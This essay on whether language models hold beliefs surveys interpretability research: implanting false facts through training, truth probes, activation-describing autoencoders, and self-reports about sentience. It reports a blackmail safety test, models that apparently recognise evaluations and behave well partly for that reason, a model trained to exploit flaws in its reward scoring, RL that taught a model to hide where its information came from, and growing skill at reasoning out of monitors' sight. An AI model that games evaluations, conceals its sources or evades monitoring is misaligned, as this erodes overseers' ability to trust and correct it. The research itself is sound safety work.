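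A probe can also compute something that the model itself never computed. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The activations might have recorded only the moves, and the probe might have learned enough of the rules to reconstruct the board. To rule this out, researchers edited the activations for a square, and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The equivalent test for the cake model would be to edit whatever activations mark 450°F as true and see whether the oven software changes. Slocum and colleagues compared the activations for different statements but did not run this test.

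### Training a model to pass the test

Training a model on documents to make it believe a false fact takes a separate run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to cover all facts with a single run. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, and before each document they put a marked slot that stated its fact. They hoped the model would then believe whatever they put in the slot, including facts it had never trained on.

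Their main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the slot or the instructions as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each doubling added about three percentage points. But these new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

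The measure is stricter than belief in that a response fails if it names the source of the information. A man who says he read in this morning's paper that the bridge is closed believes that it is closed, but he would fail this test. With "Apple Inc. was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates" in the slot, the trained model worked out Apple's age correctly from that date. In its chain of thought it wrote "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995", although it had just read this in its instructions. The response counts as belief partly because it gives a false account of where the information came from. In a separate comparison, the original model acted on the fact in 30 percent of its responses, but in only 8 percent without naming the source. After training, a larger Qwen model acted on the facts about 90 percent of the time, but at most 20 percent of the time without naming the source.

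Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to make the model stop naming its source. They rewarded it for acting on the fact without mentioning the slot or the instructions, even in its chain of thought. The belief rate rose, and on some tests the model matched models trained separately on each fact. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward was almost the same as their measure of belief, so the model may have learned to keep quiet about the source without believing the fact any more. The higher rate therefore can't be taken as a sign of stronger belief. In one earlier run, the model almost stopped reasoning and scored a perfect belief rate of 1.0.

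Training a model on a test of belief can make passing that test weaker evidence of belief. Suppose a model passes 90 percent of the time if it believes the fact and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If training on the test raises these rates to 95 and 85 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and passing is almost no evidence that the model believes the fact.

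For this reason, Sutradhar and Roger also used measures that they had not rewarded. One was the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that translates activations in the middle of the network into words. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". Just after a false fact in the slot, the original model averaged 0.534 such words per layer, compared with 0.007 after a true one. After document training, the figures were 0.013 and 0.010, which suggests that the model no longer marked the false facts as false. But the count for false statements elsewhere in the instructions also fell, from 1.74 to about a fifth of that. Training may have made the model less able to detect falsehood in general, as well as more likely to believe what was in the slot.

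Another measure was whether the model stuck to the false fact after a user had twice said it was wrong. The original model did so in 0.6 percent of conversations, the trained model in 47 percent, and the model with the extra reward in 55 percent. The reward had raised the belief rate, but it added only a little on this measure.

Training a model on a single false fact also makes it more likely to call other invented things real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, but models trained on documents about one false fact gave it 0.343. So these models may defend their implanted facts partly because they have become more credulous. Slocum and colleagues used a different mix of documents, so the effect may be smaller in their models.

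### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a representation of belief.

1. Accuracy. The representation is mostly right about things the model should know.
2. Coherence. If it marks a sentence as true, it marks a paraphrase as true and the negation as false. It also covers combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
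3. Uniformity. Researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
4. Use. The model relies on it when producing text. If a researcher switches "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, a model that normally recommends an umbrella for the rain might recommend a newspaper.

A model can have a false belief and still meet the accuracy requirement, because the requirement applies to the representation as a whole. Researchers have to use facts the model certainly knows, such as that Paris is in France, to find out how it marks a claim as true before they can discover that it marks the false claim about 450°F in the same way. Similarly, Davidson's interpreter has to assume that a stranger is mostly right before he can identify her mistakes.

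The uniformity requirement mainly helps researchers. A model that tracked truth one way for cities and another way for physics might still have beliefs, but researchers couldn't use a probe trained on cities to find out what it believed about gravity. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence of such differences even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside models partly because, in 2024, there was so little behaviour to study. They wrote that models didn't plan for the long term and had no robust way to affect the world. That reason is much weaker now that models carry out long tasks with software tools. Looking inside is still worthwhile, because a model might act on a claim that it represents as false.

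None of the four standards matches Slocum and colleagues' test of robustness. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs have to be stable over time and, if so, how stable.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that a representation isn't enough for belief, however well it meets such standards. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world. But they argue that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether models have these. They consider the way models play games suggestive but not decisive. A model that writes 450°F into oven software has used the fact, but it is harder to say whether it did so in pursuit of a goal, since that may just be the most likely text for a model with those weights to produce.

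A sceptic can therefore accept all of Slocum and colleagues' results and still deny that the model believes anything about cakes. It would be harder to say that the model believes Paris is in France but doesn't believe cakes bake at 450°F, because it learned both claims by predicting text and uses and defends them in much the same way.

### What asking adds

Slocum and colleagues also varied how many kinds of document they used while keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the same description. The variety of documents hardly affected the models' answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better when they had to use the fact in a task or an estimate. So the answer "450°F" doesn't show whether a model has connected the fact with the rest of its knowledge or learned little more than how to repeat it.

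If the other tests show that a model uses the fact, a direct answer can still clarify exactly what it believes. A recipe that says 450°F might come from a belief about cakes in general, or from an assumption that the user's oven runs cool. Asking what temperature cakes need is the quickest way to find out. The question is about cakes, so a model can answer correctly in Byrne's way, without examining itself.

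Asking the model about the belief itself works less well. Slocum and colleagues told some models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. After a simple version of the document training, the models sometimes named the right topic, but they named it about as often when asked what *true* information they had recently learned. Apparently the topic was just prominent in their processing, as "dust" was for Lindsey's models, and they had not recognised the fact as false. The models also often mentioned the fact when asked for any surprising beliefs, probably because the documents had called it surprising.

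### Two laws of gravity

According to Newton's law, gravity becomes four times weaker when the distance doubles. One of the 24 false facts is that the force falls with the cube of the distance, which would make it eight times weaker. After training on documents that stated this false law, Llama used it to solve physics problems, and it even affected Llama's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed Llama a text that stated the false law and asked what was wrong, it could pick out the law as the mistake.

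The question implied that the text contained an error, but that can't be the whole explanation. The model trained on the false Kansas result got a similar question, raised only a minor objection about a six-week abortion ban, and then repeated that the amendment had passed. The gravity model must have had something to correct the text with, presumably the inverse-square law, which would have appeared many times in its original training data.

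Someone who thinks a belief must pass every test will say that the model doesn't believe the false law. That is plausible for a model given a false fact in a prompt, which gives up the fact much as a model told to pretend does. It is less plausible for the trained model, because the false law shaped its estimates about planets even when the question didn't link them to the law. By the same standard, the model wouldn't believe Newton's law either, since it doesn't use that law to solve problems.

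The model may instead believe the false law weakly. Training seems to produce something like degrees of belief. For another absurd fact, about comments in computer code, training on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 lowered the share of answers that fitted the fact from 80 percent to 50 percent, even though the amount of training stayed the same. Or the model may have stored both laws and use one or the other depending on how the question is worded. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations would then say that the model has two conflicting beliefs, while Schwitzgebel could call its state in-between, as he does Juliet's. For Herrmann and Levinstein, the model's answers lack coherence, so it is less useful to describe it as having any belief about gravity.

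Researchers could test some of these explanations by asking each question many times. A model that believed the false law weakly should give mixed answers within each kind of question, for example using the cube in some runs of a physics problem and the square in others. A model with two conflicting beliefs should use the cube consistently in problems and the square consistently in critiques. Researchers could also reword a problem step by step until it became a critique, and see whether the answers changed gradually or all at once.

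## A model's statement and a reading of its activations disagree

A truth probe can only classify statements that researchers think to give it. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 began answering some English questions in Russian, nobody at Anthropic knew which statements to try. The researchers instead used a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences, introduced in May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer in the original language.

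### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation at a single token and layer and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to recover the activation from this description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, so there is no correct answer to check the descriptions against. The researchers instead count a description as good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

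They train the two models in two stages:

1. Another Claude model, Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists.
2. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor gets close to the original activation. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to make better use of the descriptions.

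The score for a whole set of activations is

> 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²)

Here *h* is an activation, *z* its description, *R*(*z*) the reconstruction and *m* the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned *m* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage scores 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished tools score 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle invent a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to come from the words' ordinary meanings. However, in early experiments without the first stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising.

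The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the couplet. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, named a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than names and quotations were, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. These are all claims about the text, which anyone can check, but nobody has a similar error rate for claims about what the model was thinking.

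### Tests that Claude may have recognised

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. The test checks whether Claude will blackmail him. If Claude suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real situation. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

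To find out how common this was, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response. Another model judged whether each description showed awareness of being tested, and one positive judgement was enough to count the whole transcript as aware. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in 16 percent of tests of whether it would do damage, such as deleting important files, while programming, though it never said so. The figure was 26 percent for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1 percent for real conversations on Anthropic's website. It exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

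The researchers couldn't observe what the model believed, so they varied things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measure changed as expected. One check compared evaluations with real use. In another, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like everyday requests. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences could be due to chance. They also took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the measure, and subtracting it lowered it.

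Random invention by the verbalizer can't explain these results. If it invented a test at even one token in a thousand, then with 50 chances per transcript it would flag about 5 percent of real conversations, and the actual figure was much lower. But the model may often have recognised the *format* of a test without believing that anyone was testing it, as a tutor can recognise an old exam question without thinking she is sitting the exam. The descriptions that counted as showing awareness include "Consistent with swebench task format" and a mention of a question in the style of GPQA, another benchmark. Rewriting the prompts can't show whether the model believed it was being tested or only recognised the format, because it removes the format along with the reason for suspicion. Altering the activations may not show this either, since a planted pattern can bring up the topic of testing without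 changing what the model believes.

If the model did suspect a test in the run with Kyle, it omitted a suspicion that nobody had asked about, which is different from making a false report. Its statement would have directly conflicted with the reading of its activations if someone had asked "Do you think this is a test?" and it had said no.

The tool can also miss suspicions that a model expresses. In the blackmail evaluation, the measure detected awareness less often than Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. This was partly because the 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

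Another of their experiments gives better evidence of something like belief. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at one token. Odd answers became much more common, and random changes had less effect. The model apparently relied on the information about the reward when it chose a number. The behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

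### What a model is poised to say

A model might have been able to express an unspoken suspicion if someone had asked. Researchers at Anthropic studied which states are available in this way in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They used the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that an activation tends to make a model say, whether immediately or later on. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations affects the end of the network at that token and all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts. The average is a table of numbers, *J*. The lens then gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score:

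> lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

*W* is the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for each token. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging is meant to pick out activations that are generally ready for expression, rather than those that happen to produce a word in one text.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Only a few such words are strongly active at once, and most of the network's representations are of other kinds. When the researchers suppressed the representations of such words, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. The researchers compare this division to the one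 between thoughts people can put into words and the unconscious processing that keeps them upright. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

If they are right, a model can't report many of its internal states, however honest it is. Claude's two paths for adding 36 and 59 may be an example, though nobody seems to have checked them with the lens. Beliefs should be easier to report, because a model that can use information flexibly in its reasoning can probably also put it into words. Further training might let models report more of their states.

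The lens can show that a concept is present without showing what the model believes about it. If the word "fake" appears during a safety test, the model may be representing the scenario as fake, possibly fake, or not fake. A word may also be missing because of a fault in the lens. Unless researchers extend it, the lens can only find concepts that the vocabulary expresses in a single token, and it is unreliable in roughly the first third of the network. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that calculations at some tokens were so noisy that they corrupted the average, and introduced a version that mostly discards them.

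The model's behaviour can help with the first problem. In some safety tests, removing the representations of "fake" and "fictional" brought out malicious behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. This suggests that it had been behaving well partly because it took the scenario to be unreal.

The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and mostly reverted when they removed the representations the training had added. The states behind the model's reports therefore seem to have guided its behaviour too. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on self-reports, but it also means that training a model to describe itself in a certain way can change the model.

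### Asking models whether they are sentient

Developers have a stake in what their models say about having an inner life, so users may wonder whether a model that denies being sentient believes its own denial. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, tested this with truth probes. They call a system sentient if there is something it is like to be that system.

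The researchers asked seven open models, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion weights, about 50 questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" They also asked the same questions about humans and about language models in general, and added a negated version of each. They trained three kinds of probe on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises and whether language models can secrete digital pheromones. Some copies of these questions included an instruction to always answer "yes" or always answer "no", so that the probes had to distinguish the answer a model was about to give from the answer it represented as correct. For the main model, Qwen3-32B, the best probe was almost perfectly accurate on new questions of this kind, and the other two were about 90 percent accurate.

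The models consistently said that humans are sentient and that they themselves are not. The probes gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful. Larger Qwen models denied being sentient more confidently than smaller ones.

Kaiser and Enderby contrast this with a 2025 study by Berg and colleagues, in which GPT, Claude and Gemini models often claimed to have experiences after prompts such as "focus on focus itself". When Berg and colleagues suppressed features associated with deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B, the model became more likely to say that it was conscious. Its denials may have been pretence, or suppressing role-play may have weakened the character that its developers trained it to play. In the second case, the model might fall back on ordinary human writing, in which nearly everyone who says "I" is conscious.

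The probes may be less useful for checking a model's denial that it is sentient. A model that has to answer "yes" to everything still has the right answer about bruises from its training, but a model trained to deny being sentient may have no other answer for a probe to find. Kaiser and Enderby also say that their probes seem to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, partly because the readings stay stable when a model has to give false answers. That stability shows that the probes aren't just predicting the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the model relies on what they detect.

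Kaiser and Enderby take the denials and the readings together as evidence that these models are not sentient. They would be evidence of this if a model's opinion about its own sentience depended on whether it is sentient. But if that opinion comes from articles about AI and from sample conversations, a sincere denial is like a patient saying her liver is healthy because she read it in a leaflet. The results are better evidence that the models are not lying than that they are not sentient.

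### Training for better self-reports

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, explain how training can lead a model either to claim feelings or to deny them. The model learns from people who write about their own pains and wishes, so it will tend to write as though it had them too. Human raters may then reward or penalise such statements, and the developer may add explicit instructions about them. A company's model could therefore claim to have feelings one year and deny having any the next, without any change in whether it has them. Perez and Long concluded that self-reports from the models of the time were no evidence about their internal states.

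One proposal is to train models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, such as how likely they are to get a particular problem right. At the same time, developers would remove or limit whatever biases the answers to the disputed questions, for example by filtering human self-descriptions out of the training data and tracking what a model could have learned from papers on AI consciousness. A model that learned to answer new kinds of checkable questions by drawing on its internal states might do the same when asked whether it was in pain.

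Plunkett and colleagues later found some support for the first part of this, since training GPT-4o to explain some of its choices also improved its explanations of other choices. Generalizing from questions researchers can check to questions they can't is harder. The experiments on people's explanations of their choices suggest that accuracy about one kind of state doesn't guarantee accuracy about another.

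To tell whether the training has worked, Perez and Long suggest testing whether a model answers related questions consistently, whether similar models agree, and how well its answers survive contrary evidence and further training. A model drilled to deny having feelings could pass all of these tests. Perez and Long also suggest looking inside the network for a plausible cause of the report, such as a prediction of low reward in the case of pain. Drilling a model to pass this test would be harder, but the test requires some idea of what pain in a language model would consist of. Kaiser and Enderby also looked inside the models they tested, but those models had not had the training that Perez and Long think would make the reports worth checking.

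### "I have no beliefs"

Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT believes things because it knows things. A chatbot's statement "I have no beliefs" seems to be a problem for them, since we might expect a system that knows so much to be right about itself. A good reply open to them is that anyone who cites the denial as testimony is already treating the model as having a view of the matter, and so at least one belief. If the model has no beliefs, its denial has no more authority than a recorded announcement. They can add that training would explain the denial whether or not the model has beliefs.

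On the usual understanding of the words, the statement that one has no beliefs can't be both sincere and true, because saying it sincerely requires believing it. The statement isn't a contradiction, though, since plenty of things have no beliefs. It is more like "I am in a dreamless sleep", which is true of many people every night but which none of them could sincerely say at the time.

A model could avoid this problem by meaning something narrower. It might mean that it has no convictions that carry over from one conversation to the next, which could be both sincere and true. In Chalmers's terms, it could also quasi-believe that it has no beliefs in the full sense, and be right. Hattangadi and Schoubye would say that its words mean nothing, and so are neither true nor false. "I am not sentient" doesn't have the same problem, at least if something can have beliefs without having experiences,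 because a model could then sincerely and correctly believe that it isn't sentient.

Suppose a model outputs "I have no beliefs," and a reliable truth probe indicates that the model represents this sentence as true. If representing a sentence as true amounts to believing it, the model has a belief, and the sentence is false. If it doesn't, the probe hasn't shown that the model is sincere about this or anything else. So the probe's reading can't confirm the statement, even though it agrees with it.

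### Whether to trust the activation reader more

Overruling a model's statement because of a reading also requires assumptions, much as in the case of the mother and the brain reader. For a tool that writes descriptions, the first is that the text is faithful to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer, like any language model, might infer more than the activation contains. They still prefer it to asking the model afterwards whether it had suspected a test, since the model could then reconsider the whole conversation and reach a new conclusion, or lie. They speculate that the verbalizer is less able to draw new conclusions, because it sees only one activation, and has less reason to lie, because its training rewards it for conveying what the activation contains.

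However, the verbalizer's descriptions aren't independent evidence about the model, because the verbalizer started as a copy of that model. The researchers tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Part of that model's training data described these flaws in an invented study from Oxford. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions named the study, although the texts used to train the autoencoder did not include the documents about it. This information could have come from the activations or from the verbalizer's own weights. The difference may not matter to an investigator who wants to know what has been done to the model, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model was thinking at a particular moment.

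In the same test, automated auditors without access to the training data uncovered the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when they could use the tool, compared with less than 3 percent when they couldn't. A version of the tool trained on a later layer didn't mention the flaws in the scoring system, so even a good description of one layer can leave out something important.

The second assumption is that a model believes what it represents. A model that reads a detective story may represent the butler as guilty without believing that anyone has committed a crime, and recognising the format of a test may be similar. The third assumption is that the labels are sound. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge 97 percent of the time. So the judge applied their standard well, but their agreement can't show that what they called awareness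 was a belief.

Behaviour is the best check on all three assumptions. If a description is faithful and the model believes its content, changing the described state should change what the model does in other tasks, including tasks that don't mention the topic. The experiments with the rewarded numbers and the word "fake" were partial tests of this kind. Without such a test, two activation readers may agree only because they detect the same topic.

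Other methods can also settle part of a dispute and leave the rest open. In another case study, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a software tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 itself, and a trace of the computation confirmed this. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. That interpretation seems more natural, but the trace doesn't confirm it.

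There is no general reason to trust a reading of a model's activations over the model's own statement. The reading deserves more weight when training or self-interest could have shaped the statement and an intervention shows that the model acts on the state the reading identifies. A reading that rests on a single description, or shows only that a topic was active, deserves less weight.

Developers may soon have to rely on such tools more. In December's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly. A monitor that is sometimes wrong can still be useful, because it only has to pick out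 conversations to investigate, but overruling what a model says about its own beliefs takes stronger evidence.
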